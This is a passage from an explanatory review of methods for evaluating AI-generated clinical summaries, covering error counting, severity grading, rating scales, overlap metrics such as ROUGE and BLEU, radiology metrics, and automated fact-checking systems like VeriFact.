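The overall rate also averages results from very different experiments. In one, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of all the hallucinations in the study, compared with nine when GPT-4 used a structured prompt and no extraction step. Among the best prompts, one produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions, while another produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions.

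Those best results are encouraging, but they come from only 25 notes each. A system that makes no major omissions in 25 notes could still make them in as many as 11% of notes, at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers also improved their prompts by studying errors and retesting on consultations from the same small collection, so new consultations might produce more errors.

To show that fewer than one text in a thousand contains an error, doctors would have to check about 3,000 texts and find no errors. If two doctors checked each text and each was paid £5 per text, the checking alone would cost £30,000, and a new version of the system would require another round. Manual checking is therefore a very expensive way to prove that serious errors are rare, but it is practical for finding out what kinds of errors a system makes and for comparing versions that differ a lot.

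All the researchers worked for the note-writing company Tortus AI, and one was its chief executive. The senior clinicians who settled disagreements were also on the company's team, and two of the researchers reviewed all the annotations and scored the errors' impact on safety. None of this shows that the counts are wrong, but the paper's main text does not report how often the outside doctors agreed with each other or how often the company's clinicians overruled them. Those decisions can greatly affect the error count. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instructions to an AI reviewer, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

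### How serious is each error?

If errors aren't graded by severity, writing a potassium of 5.6 instead of 5.9 counts the same as falsely writing "No known drug allergies". Researchers rarely do more than count errors. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, a review of 30 such studies found only one that analysed the risk to patients.

Beyond the division into major and minor, Asgari and colleagues adapted a method from safety standards for medical devices. It combines the likelihood of an error with its worst plausible consequence, to give a risk score from 1 to 5:

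| Consequence | Very low likelihood | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A "minor" consequence is inconvenience or a slight injury to one patient who soon recovers. A "major" one includes the death of one patient, and a "catastrophic" one includes the deaths of several. The grid usefully prompts people to discuss consequences, but its scores need careful interpretation. A very unlikely death and a highly likely inconvenience both score 2, though few hospitals would want to treat them alike.

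The likelihood scale is also hard to apply to small samples. "Very low" means errors in fewer than 1% of notes, and a test on 25 notes can't establish a rate that low, because one note with an error is already 4% of the sample.

Consequences are even harder to judge, because they depend on what the reader does next. A doctor who reads that the invented patient received gentamicin may check the drug chart and lose two minutes. Another may blame the drug for the rise in creatinine and stop looking for the real cause. Graders have to imagine how a reader would respond, and two graders may imagine different responses.

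Written definitions seem to help graders agree. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes how language models graded details from consultations as critical, supporting or peripheral. Two versions of the same model family graded 171 details without a rubric (a written description of what belongs in each grade), and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.18. With a rubric, two models from different families graded 683 details and reached a kappa of 0.66. The rubric probably explains much of the improvement, but the models and the details also changed.

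The models also graded more severely with the rubric, and one model family's grades with and without it agreed at a kappa of only 0.39. A rubric can make graders consistent with each other, but kappa doesn't measure whether their grades are medically correct.

Two clinicians, one an author of the study and the other unconnected with it, therefore graded errors without seeing the models' grades. Of their 32 grades, 25 matched the models' exactly, and none was more than one grade away. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because on a three-grade scale a larger difference is possible only if a critical error is graded as peripheral, or the reverse. A difference of one grade can still decide whether an error counts as critical.

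Fox and colleagues report that all four of the author's disagreements were towards higher severity, while the outside clinician's tended towards lower severity. The two never graded the same error, so these figures do not show how well doctors agree. A study that relies on severity grades should have at least two clinicians grade the same errors, and should publish both their kappa and the rubric.

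### Rating scales

The best-known scale for clinical notes is PDQI-9, the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument. A rater reads the note and scores each item from 1 to 5, so the total runs from 9 to 45. A newer scale, PDSQI-9, is for summaries that language models write from a patient's notes. It keeps seven of the items and replaces two:

| Item | What the rater judges | PDQI-9 | PDSQI-9 |
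|---|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date | Does it have the latest results and recommendations? | Yes | No |
| Cited | Do its claims point to the right source notes? | No | Yes |
| Accurate | Is it free of incorrect information? | Yes | Yes |
| Thorough | Does it cover everything important to this patient? | Yes | Yes |
| Useful | Is the content relevant and valuable? | Yes | Yes |
| Organized | Does its structure help the reader follow events? | Yes | Yes |
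| Comprehensible | Is it clear and unambiguous? | Yes | Yes |
| Succinct | Is it brief and free of repetition? | Yes | Yes |
| Synthesized | Does it show an understanding of the patient's condition? | Yes | Yes |
| Internally consistent | Do all its parts agree with each other? | Yes | No |
| Stigmatizing | Is it free of language that stigmatizes the patient? | No | Yes |

The item "accurate" covers the misstatements and hallucinations that annotators mark, and "thorough" covers the omissions. Most of the other items concern the quality of the writing, which is worth measuring because error marking would not detect a summary that has no errors but is too long or muddled to use on a busy ward.

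An early study of PDQI-9 found good agreement between raters. In *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*, Stetson, Bakken and colleagues (2012) had 31 physicians rate admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares how much scores differ between notes with how much they differ between raters of the same note. The result was 0.83, where 1 would mean that all raters gave the same note the same score.

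The scale then failed badly in an emergency department. Fox and colleagues report that pairs of staff scored 220 notes, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.07, almost no relationship. One note received 18 points from one rater and 41 from the other. The raters had no training in the scale, spent only two to four minutes on each note, and had no source to check it against. One of them gave every note a 4 for accuracy, explaining that it was impossible to judge without having been at the consultation.

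The nine items still rose and fell together in the emergency scores, as they had for Stetson and colleagues. Researchers call this internal consistency and often report it as a strength, but it can also mean that raters form one general impression of a note and score all nine items by it. If so, a rater could give a fluent summary a high score for accuracy without checking any of it.

PDSQI-9 has better evidence, at least for its intended use. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), seven physicians completed 779 evaluations, taking 10 to 11 minutes per evaluation. The intraclass correlation was 0.87, but Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was only 0.58, and only 0.39 for the "accurate" item. Some of the researchers work for Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records.

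Part of the gap may arise because an intraclass correlation can describe the average of several raters' scores, which is steadier than any one rater's score, while alpha always describes individual scores. A hospital that plans to have one doctor rate each summary should give more weight to the lower figures. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, an alpha of 0.39 is far too low to support a conclusion about accuracy.

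There is some evidence that raters agree more when they look for specific errors first. The two students in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues also rated summaries from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Before rating consistency with the source, they had to mark every hallucination, and the instructions tied each score to what they had marked. Their alpha was 0.78 for consistency, compared with 0.43 for fluency and 0.22 for coherence, which they rated without marking errors first. Agreement may have been lower for fluency and coherence because those qualities are more subjective. Starting from a list of errors also lets someone who doubts the score check the list.

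An average score can hide the most serious error, even when raters agree perfectly. Suppose a summary is excellent except that it says "No known drug allergies" about a patient who has had anaphylaxis to penicillin. A strict rater gives it 1 for accuracy and 5 for each of the other eight PDQI-9 items, which makes 41 out of 45, an average of 4.6. If the other 99 summaries in the test are perfect, the average accuracy score is 4.96.

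*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* reports the full spread of scores as well as the averages, so readers can look for low scores. A language model's summaries of emergency patients averaged about 4 out of 5 for completeness, slightly below physicians' summaries. But 12 of the 150 ratings for the model's summaries were a 2, compared with three of the 150 for the physicians'. The ratings don't record what was missing from the low-scoring summaries, which anyone deciding whether to use the system would want to know.

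## Why can a fluent, high-scoring summary be clinically wrong?

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so developers usually compare versions of a system with automatic scores. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) found 18 earlier studies of software that writes clinical notes, discharge summaries or similar documents. Thirteen of them reported automatic scores, typically ROUGE. This overlap metric measures how closely a generated text resembles a reference text, a human-written summary of the same source. The calculation doesn't use the source, so a summary can score well while contradicting the patient's record.

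### How overlap metrics work

In the invented patient's record, gentamicin was ordered, cancelled half an hour later and never given. Suppose a nurse writes the reference text "Gentamicin was not given overnight". One system produces the false summary "Gentamicin was given overnight", and another produces the true summary "The antibiotic order was cancelled".

ROUGE-1 counts shared words. Precision is the share of the generated words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference words that also appear in the generated text. F1 combines the two:

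F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

All four words of the false sentence appear in the reference, so its precision is 1. It contains four of the reference's five words, so its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89. The true sentence shares only the word "was" with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.2.

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

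BLEU, which IBM researchers designed for machine translation, relies on precision. It calculates what share of the generated single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences appear in the reference, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. Precision alone would reward very short texts, so BLEU multiplies the result by a penalty of exp(1 − r/c) when the generated text has fewer words (c) than the reference (r). The gentamicin sentences are too short for the full formula, because neither shares a three-word sequence with the reference and the geometric mean is therefore zero. With single words and pairs only, the false sentence scores

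exp(1 − 5/4) × √(4/4 × 2/3) ≈ 0.64

and the true sentence, which shares no pair with the reference, scores zero.

| Metric | "Gentamicin was given overnight" (false) | "The antibiotic order was cancelled" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| BLEU, words and pairs only | 0.64 | 0 |

BERTScore is a later metric that gives credit for paraphrase. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the token in context. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. For each token in the generated text, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the reference, and the average of these similarities is its precision. Matching each reference token to the generated text in the same way gives recall, and F1 combines the two as before.

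This probably raises the true sentence's score, since "antibiotic" and "gentamicin" are related, but it does little to penalize the missing "not". Suppose, for illustration, that the four shared words each have a similarity of 0.95 and the closest match for "not" has 0.60. Precision is then 0.95, recall is 0.88 and F1 is 0.91. Any average over all the words will treat "not" as one word among many. The omission affects the score even less in longer texts. If a 300-word summary matches its reference exactly except for one missing "not", its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.998.

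Using ROUGE is still defensible. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation*, which scores notes that language models wrote from consultations, argues that clinical notes usually name drugs, findings and diagnoses in exact terms, so shared words are a practical guide to how much of the reference a note has recovered. ROUGE also works on notes of any length, while BERTScore may need long ones cut short. But shared words are a better guide to omissions than to misstatements. A summary that omits enoxaparin will lose a little recall, but the false gentamicin sentence names the right drug and would score 0.80 on ROUGE-1 recall, the version the study used.

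### Reiter's case against BLEU

Data-to-text researchers knew about this problem long before large language models. In *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics for Automatically Evaluating Natural Language Generation Systems* (2009), Reiter and Belz compared automatic scores with people's judgements of weather forecasts that software had written from numerical data. They concluded that the scores were not a useful measure of the quality of the content. They thought the scores might usefully measure the quality of the language, though the evidence for this was weaker than they would have liked.

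*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. The evidence supported using BLEU for its original purpose, helping developers of translation systems see whether a change had made a system better or worse. It did not support using BLEU outside translation, to judge individual texts, or to test scientific hypotheses. Scoring one patient's summary with BLEU means using it outside translation and to judge an individual text.

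### Do the scores follow clinicians' error counts?

Moramarco's team, from the digital health company Babylon and the University of Aberdeen, tested the scores on notes from mock consultations. The source was a transcript of speech, so the results may not apply to summaries of data. Five GPs listened to 57 consultations and corrected five notes for each. Language models had written four of the notes and the consulting doctor the fifth, but the GPs were not told this. They listed every incorrect statement and omission, and the software timed their corrections.

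The researchers then compared these counts with 18 automatic metrics using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two measures rank the same notes. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They reversed the signs where necessary, so that higher always means closer agreement with the GPs. Some of the results, averaged over three different reference texts, were:

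| Metric | Incorrect statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| BLEU | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Number of sentences in the note | 0.52 | 0.18 |

An accuracy metric should at least outperform the sentence count in the last row, which doesn't measure accuracy. Longer notes contained more incorrect statements, and sentence count predicted those errors better than BLEU or ROUGE-1 and about as well as BERTScore. The metrics predicted omissions much better than sentence count did.

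ROUGE-L precision, which falls when a note contains words that the reference lacks, tracked incorrect statements fairly well. ROUGE-L recall, which falls when reference words are missing from the note, tracked omissions. F1 combines the two, so researchers who report only F1 lose this distinction.

Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It doesn't measure meaning, and it can fail as badly as any other metric on a single sentence. For example, deleting "not " from the gentamicin reference gives a distance of only four. Yet overall it did about as well as BERTScore. Moramarco and colleagues suggest that this is because Levenshtein distance, like editing times and error counts, measures how much work a note needs.

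They also tried a metric based on medical concepts. It extracted medical terms from both texts, matched them to the standard vocabulary SNOMED CT, and calculated F1 over the terms. Its correlation was 0.45 for both kinds of error, lower than BERTScore's on each. Matching terms can miss mistakes in what the note claims about them.

BLEU's correlation with editing time depended heavily on the reference. It was 0.64 when the reference was the GP's corrected version of the generated note, 0.38 when it was the consulting doctor's note, and only 0.10 when it was the notes the GP had made while listening. The first figure is inflated because the corrected version keeps most of the generated note's wording. A hospital would have such a reference for a new summary only if a clinician had already corrected it.

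These correlations probably also overstate how useful the metrics would be today. The systems were ten versions of BART, a much smaller and older language model, chosen to make a wide range of errors, and their notes averaged 3.9 incorrect statements each. Ranking notes is far easier when some are terrible than when two good systems each make one serious error in every few notes. On the other hand, the GPs' counts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 for incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions, so even a very good metric could not have matched them perfectly.

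Overlap is even less informative when the source is an entire hospital stay. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026) describes a system that writes discharge summaries from all the notes of an admission. Its overlap scores were uniformly low, partly because discharge summaries often express the content of earlier notes in different words. The researchers used ROUGE and BLEU only as a rough guide and relied on people who followed links from each statement to the passages that supported it. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues describe the same difficulty for consultation notes in *An Investigation of Evaluation Methods in Automatic Medical Note Generation*, because a reference is only one of many possible correct summaries.

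Correlation studies also don't control which errors the notes contain. A metric can appear to detect misstatements because the notes that contain them are also longer or worse written. Planting a known error in an otherwise unchanged note avoids this problem. Dahlberg, Käenniemi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, which combines a systematic review of evaluation methods with a benchmark in three languages. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an LLM judge in their benchmark responded about half as strongly to deleted content as to altered content. That result doesn't directly apply to ROUGE, but the same experiment is easy to run on any metric, and the gentamicin example is a one-sentence version of it.

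### The reference text can be wrong

Overlap metrics treat the reference as correct and complete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this assumption on two public collections of consultations with clinician-written notes. PriMock57 contains the 57 British consultations that Moramarco's team used, and ACI-Bench contains simulated American clinic visits. A language model, instructed to accept valid paraphrases, compared 98 of the notes with their transcripts.

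All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Of the 886 material discrepancies, 495 were missing facts, 196 were errors, 102 were statements that the transcript did not support, and 93 were cases where the doctor had been unsure but the note was definite. For example, one doctor told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a contusion as the diagnosis.

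The 100% figure depends on a strict AI auditor, and the researchers sell evaluation software. They also point out that the PriMock57 notes are brief by design, which increases the number of missing facts. The GPs in Moramarco's study found far fewer problems in the doctors' notes on the same consultations, an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per note, although they assessed only the part that records the patient's account. Even these lower figures mean that a typical reference contains an error.

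In one of those errors, a doctor wrote that the patient's wife and children had been vomiting. On the recording, the patient said that one child had vomited and that his wife and the other child were well. Because the doctor's note is the reference, a system that repeated the mistake would score higher than one that reported the facts correctly.

A summary scores lower when it includes a fact missing from the reference. Suppose a reference for the invented patient reads "Potassium rose to 5.9" and leaves out the penicillin allergy. A summary with exactly those words has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 1. If a system adds "Anaphylaxis to penicillin", its precision drops to 4/7 and its F1 to 0.73. A developer choosing by score would pick the system that omits the allergy.

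### Scoring against events in the data

When the source consists of readings, evaluators don't need a reference text, because a program can work out from the data what a summary should mention. Shukla and colleagues used this approach in their March 2026 benchmark on remote monitoring of people with dementia. They kept 100 of the dataset's 2,803 patient-days for testing, and each system wrote one summary per patient-day.

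The program derived two kinds of event from fixed rules. An abnormality is a vital sign outside its normal range, such as a heart rate below 50 or above 90 beats per minute. A duration event is a period of at least 30 minutes during which the readings stay outside the range. Event recall is then

recall = events the summary mentions / events in the data

A summary gets credit for an event only if it names the vital sign and describes it as abnormal, for example with "high blood pressure". If a patient had a high heart rate, a low temperature and high blood pressure on the same day, and the summary mentioned only the high blood pressure, its abnormality recall would be one in three.

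The researchers also calculated three conventional scores. Two of them, SummaC and AlignScore, use language models to estimate how well the source supports the summary. The third was a clarity score, for which GPT-4o-mini rated each summary's coherence, readability and professional tone from 1 to 5.

| Input | Model | Abnormalities recalled | SummaC | AlignScore | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
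| Raw readings | Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 3.27 |
| Raw readings | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0.57 | 0.31 | 4.00 |
| Raw readings | Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 0.28 | 0.39 | 1.70 |
| Raw readings | Gemma 3 27B | 2.1% | 0.55 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 0.44 | 0.23 | 3.38 |
| Statistics | Llama 3 8B | 33.3% | 0.64 | 0.28 | 4.00 |
| Statistics | Gemma 3 12B | 27.1% | 0.65 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
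| Statistics | Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 0.55 | 0.39 | 1.79 |
| Plots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 0.38 | 0.16 | 2.71 |

Llama 3 8B shows most clearly that a summary can be fluent but useless. When given raw readings, it mentioned none of the abnormalities but scored 4.00 for clarity, the joint highest in the study. When given statistics, it mentioned a third of the abnormalities and its clarity score was the same. Gemini had the best recall but the lowest AlignScore and a middling clarity score.

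Across the nine rows, abnormality recall has a rank correlation of −0.01 with clarity, 0 with SummaC and −0.33 with AlignScore. Nine rows are too few for precise estimates, but there is no sign that any of the three scores would have helped a hospital choose the system that reported the most abnormalities.

SummaC and AlignScore are useful for estimating whether the source supports what a summary contains. But a summary that leaves out every abnormality can still be fully supported, so a high score is not evidence that nothing important is missing.

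Only Gemini received plots, and the other four models are small, so the table doesn't show which input is best. Recall with statistics was still surprisingly low. The models only had to repeat the flags for abnormal values, but the best of the four left out almost two thirds of the abnormalities.

Gemini also recalled 100% of the duration events, compared with 0% to 60% for the others. Every duration figure in the study is a multiple of 20%, which is consistent with a test set of only five such events. If so, a perfect score means five out of five, and the true recall rate could easily be much lower.

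Event recall does not check whether the numbers are right. A summary that correctly mentions high blood pressure gets full credit even if it gives the peak as 150 instead of 188, while one that gives the right figure without calling it high gets none. The rules also give all abnormalities equal weight. A heart rate of 92 after climbing the stairs counts as an event, though a good nurse might leave it out, so low event recall does not necessarily mean a high rate of clinically important omissions.

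A summary that mentions more types of measurement doesn't necessarily report more abnormalities. Llama 3.2 3B, given statistics, mentioned 99% of the available types but only 18.8% of the abnormalities. Gemma 3 27B mentioned 15.6% of the types and 36.7% of the abnormalities. Gemma's summaries may have been closer to what a clinician wants, since normal readings often need no comment.

### Metrics for radiology reports

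Radiology researchers have gone furthest in scoring clinical content instead of word overlap. The source is an image, usually a chest X-ray, and the reference is the radiologist's report on it.

RadGraph F1 uses a model that marks the anatomy and observations in each report, labels every observation as present, absent or uncertain, and links it to its location. Suppose the reference reads "No pneumothorax in the left lung" and the generated report reads "Pneumothorax in the left lung". A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.91. RadGraph should label the pneumothorax as absent in the first report and present in the second, so only two of the three terms match, "left" and "lung". The link between those two terms also matches, but the link between the pneumothorax and the lung doesn't. RadGraph F1 is the average of 2/3 and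 1/2, which is 0.58. This is clearly better than 0.91, but still high for a report that gets its only finding wrong.

Yu and colleagues introduced RadGraph F1 in *Evaluating progress in automatic chest X-ray radiology report generation* (2023). Six radiologists compared 200 pairs of reports and counted errors in six categories: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations, wrong severity, comparisons with earlier scans that the reference did not make, and missing comparisons. The researchers also built RadCliQ, which combines RadGraph F1, BLEU, BERTScore and a fourth similarity score to predict how many errors a radiologist would find. It ranked reports more like the radiologists did than any existing metric. However, two of its four components are the general-purpose scores that fail on the gentamicin sentences, and RadCliQ gives a developer a number without identifying the errors.

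*GREEN* (Ostmeier and colleagues, 2024) solves the second problem. A language model trained for the task compares the two reports, lists the errors in the same six categories, and judges whether each is clinically significant. The score is

GREEN = matching findings / (matching findings + significant errors)

The metric's results agreed more closely with the six radiologists' error counts, and with the preferences of two experts who compared reports, than earlier metrics did. Because it lists the errors, a radiologist can check whether a low score is fair. But it weights every significant error equally, so a report with four matching findings and one significant error scores 0.8 whether the error is missing a pneumothorax or calling a moderately enlarged heart mildly enlarged.

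*CLEAR* (2025) breaks the comparison down further. It first checks whether the two reports agree on which conditions are present. For each condition that is present, it then compares five attributes: whether the finding is new, how it has changed, its severity, its location and any recommendation. Separate results are more useful than a single score when a team wants to know whether its system gets location wrong more often than severity.

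The general design would suit summaries of patient data, but the metrics can't simply be reused. RadGraph's labels come from chest X-ray reports and don't cover drug doses or the times of blood tests, so it wasn't built to detect a potassium given as 5.6 instead of 5.9. All four metrics also depend on the radiologist's report. If the radiologist overlooked a small pneumothorax and the system correctly reported it, GREEN would count that finding as an error.

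## How can software check what a summary says?

A program that checks a summary against its source has to decide, for each claim, whether the data support it. Counting the verdicts gives a score, claim precision:

claim precision = claims that the source supports / all claims in the text

The summary of the invented night makes five claims. The record supports only the two about oxygen flow and creatinine, so the summary's claim precision is 2/5, or 40%.

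A summary containing only "Creatinine is rising" would have 100% precision, so missing facts need a separate measure. Padding the summary with three true but trivial sentences would also raise precision, to 5/8, or 63%, but the next doctor would still read that the patient had received gentamicin. A reader can at least look up the verdict on each claim, though those verdicts are hard to get right.

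### Turning claims into queries

If the source is a database, a program can translate each claim into a query. For example, "Potassium was 5.6 at 06:00" becomes a query for this patient's potassium result at 06:00. The database returns 5.9, and the program flags the mismatch. The comparison is exact, and a computer can search 28,800 oxygen readings as easily as two potassium results.

This check can fail when a claim is translated into a query. For the false gentamicin claim, a query on the table of doses given returns nothing, so the program flags the claim. If the query uses the table of orders instead, it returns an entry at 23:10 and the program passes the claim.

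*Dossier: Fact Checking in Electronic Health Records while Preserving Patient Privacy* applies the method to patients' charts. Its software picks out the medical concepts in a claim and passes them to a language model, along with a description of the database's tables. The model then writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, without ever receiving the patient's record. Doctors who cannot read SQL can still use the rows the query returns to judge whether it matches the claim. For the gentamicin claim, they would see an order but no dose.

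The most informative comparison of checking programs used basketball reports. Thomson and Reiter wanted a cheaper replacement for their three annotators, so they set a public challenge and reported the results in *Generation Challenges* (Thomson and Reiter, 2021). The annotators marked the mistakes in 90 reports that three neural systems had generated from match statistics. Competing teams received 60 of these reports for development. Thomson and Reiter withheld the other 30, which contained 622 mistakes, until the teams had submitted their checkers.

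The four teams used very different methods. Eurecom's program relied most on querying the data. It extracted claims such as "18 points", added the player's name, and looked up the figure. The program from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University used rules to write facts from the data as sentences, then used a language model to compare each sentence of the report with the most similar of these. The National Institute of Japanese Literature used rules for names and words, and a classifier that predicted what each number referred to. Laval University's software highlighted suspicious words, and for a second entry one person checked the report using the highlights.

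The table gives recall, the percentage of real mistakes that an entry found, followed by precision, the percentage of its flags that were real mistakes.

| Type of mistake | Charles and Pompeu Fabra | Japanese Literature | Laval, software only | Eurecom | Laval with one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 75 / 85 | 36 / 97 | 59 / 79 | 0 / – | 92 / 94 |
| Number | 78 / 75 | 70 / 42 | 44 / 35 | 21 / 33 | 86 / 88 |
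| Word | 51 / 48 | 35 / 30 | 36 / 14 | 1 / 10 | 68 / 73 |
| Context | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – | 75 / 40 |
| Not checkable | 0 / – | 0 / – | 50 / 19 | 0 / – | 24 / 39 |
| All | 69 / 76 | 52 / 49 | 50 / 33 | 8 / 31 | 84 / 88 |

The best program found over two thirds of the mistakes, and about a quarter of its flags were false alarms. Eurecom found few mistakes overall, partly because it looked only for wrong numbers and for words with a direct match in the data, such as "defeated". But it also missed four in five wrong numbers. Checking a number against the right field should almost always reveal an error, so most of these failures probably arose earlier, in finding the claims or matching them to the data.

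All four programs missed the same 84 mistakes. Only 27 of these were simple, such as statistics credited to the wrong player. Another 26 involved comparisons between the teams, such as one team "out-scoring" the other 28–28. Fourteen were in sentences like "The only other Net to reach double figures in points was Ben McLemore". To check that sentence, a program has to find every Nets player with at least ten points and confirm that the report has already mentioned the others. Eleven mistakes needed data from outside the match, and six concerned groups of players.

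A program can check a copied number against one cell of a table. To check a calculation or an inference, it has to identify the right cells and combine them correctly. "The only other abnormal finding was a rise in creatinine" would be hard to check for the same reason. The invented patient's creatinine did rise, but the sentence is false if the summary has so far mentioned only potassium, because the patient also had a fever and a desaturation. The Charles and Pompeu Fabra program could not have caught this kind of mistake, because it examined each sentence separately.

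Today's language models would probably find more of the 84. But they also make fewer simple copying mistakes when they write, and Thomson and Reiter warned that as writing systems improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes will be hard to detect.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two passages, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, the source is used as the premise and a claim from the summary as the hypothesis. A claim that the source contradicts is a misstatement, and a claim that it neither supports nor contradicts is a hallucination. The model takes text as input, so software must first write out the data as sentences, which is easy for a record with a dozen fields but impractical for a night of readings taken every second.

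Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, used this method on summaries of menstrual-health data written for patients. Each record described one day, with fields such as the day of the cycle, sleep, resting heart rate, temperature trend and symptoms. A computer model of the menstrual cycle generated the 500 records and left some fields blank, as real users of health trackers do. Three language models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B and the small Phi-4-mini) summarised every record with three different prompts, producing 4,500 summaries. The first prompt was basic. The second added instructions to stay with the evidence, preserve uncertainty and avoid diagnoses. The third also supplied plain-language definitions of medical terms.

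The results below are averages over the three models.

| Measure | How software calculates it | Basic prompt | Instructions | Instructions and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness violation | Share of claims that the source does not entail | 24.2% | 18.8% | 17.8% |
| Epistemic misalignment | Share of claims about uncertain data without a word such as "may" or "likely" | 29.7% | 26.3% | 24.8% |
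| Diagnostic overreach | Share of summaries that name a disease absent from the record | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Omission drift | Share of important fields that the summary does not entail | 22.0% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Urgency | Tone from 0 (reassuring) to 1 (alarming), as an LLM judge rates it | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Reading level | US school grade, from the lengths of sentences and words | 8.6 | 10.6 | 11.0 |

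The instructions raised average claim precision, which is one minus the faithfulness violation rate, from 75.8% to 81.2%, and all three models improved. They also stated uncertain findings more cautiously, but this measure only detects hedging words. A model told to preserve uncertainty will use more of them, whether or not it puts them in the right places.

Adding definitions to the prompt helped little, even though the scoring favoured summaries written that way. The entailment model could check those summaries against both the record and the definitions, so it counted a correct explanation of heart rate variability as supported. It counted the same explanation as a violation in summaries from the other two prompts. Some of the 24.2% are therefore probably true statements about medicine rather than errors about the patient.

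However, the summaries became harder to read. The instructions alone raised the reading level by two school grades, a serious drawback in text for patients. GPT-4o's summary of one record grew from 92 words to 124 with the instructions and 191 with the definitions. The grade formula may exaggerate the effect of the definitions, because it counts a long medical term as difficult even when the next sentence explains it.

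No clinician or other expert compared the automatic verdicts with their own, so the proportion of violations that were real errors is unknown. Ayadi and colleagues call their measures proxies and name the lack of expert comparison as the most important gap. For example, the rate of diagnostic overreach at first seemed to rise sharply with the instructions and definitions. When the researchers read the flagged summaries, they found that nearly all had mentioned pregnancy or ectopic pregnancy while explaining fertility. Without those two terms, the rate was at most 0.6% for any model and prompt. The study reports no similar check of the faithfulness flags.

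### VeriFact

A patient's chart is usually too long to serve as a single premise. In *VeriFact* (2025), Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues at Stanford describe a system that finds the parts relevant to each claim. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrites the summary and every note in the chart as atomic claims, simple sentences that each make one statement. The sentences from the notes go into a searchable database. For each claim in the summary, the software searches the database by embedding and by shared words and retrieves up to 50 sentences, which another model ranks by relevance. Llama then compares the claim with the retrieved sentences and gives a verdict with a reason.

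The verdict is "supported", "not supported" (the chart contradicts the claim or backs only part of it) or "not addressed" (the chart does not mention it). In one published example, a summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct, VeriFact labeled 27 of the 30 claims "supported", a claim precision of 90%. The summary stated that doctors had put in a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact flagged this claim because, according to the nursing notes, the tube was for a procedure. A quick reader would probably miss this kind of error, since the patient did have a breathing tube and only the reason was wrong.

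The researchers tested VeriFact on the records of 100 patients from a Boston hospital. For each patient they used two accounts of the hospital stay, one by a doctor and one by Llama. The source records were intensive care notes and reports on scans and heart tests, so the results are only indirect evidence about summaries of raw measurements. Twenty-five clinicians checked the statements, three to each statement, and the majority verdict became the standard. The checking took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per verdict. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues released the final dataset in 2026 as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. It has 13,070 statements, and verdicts from Llama and several other families of models.

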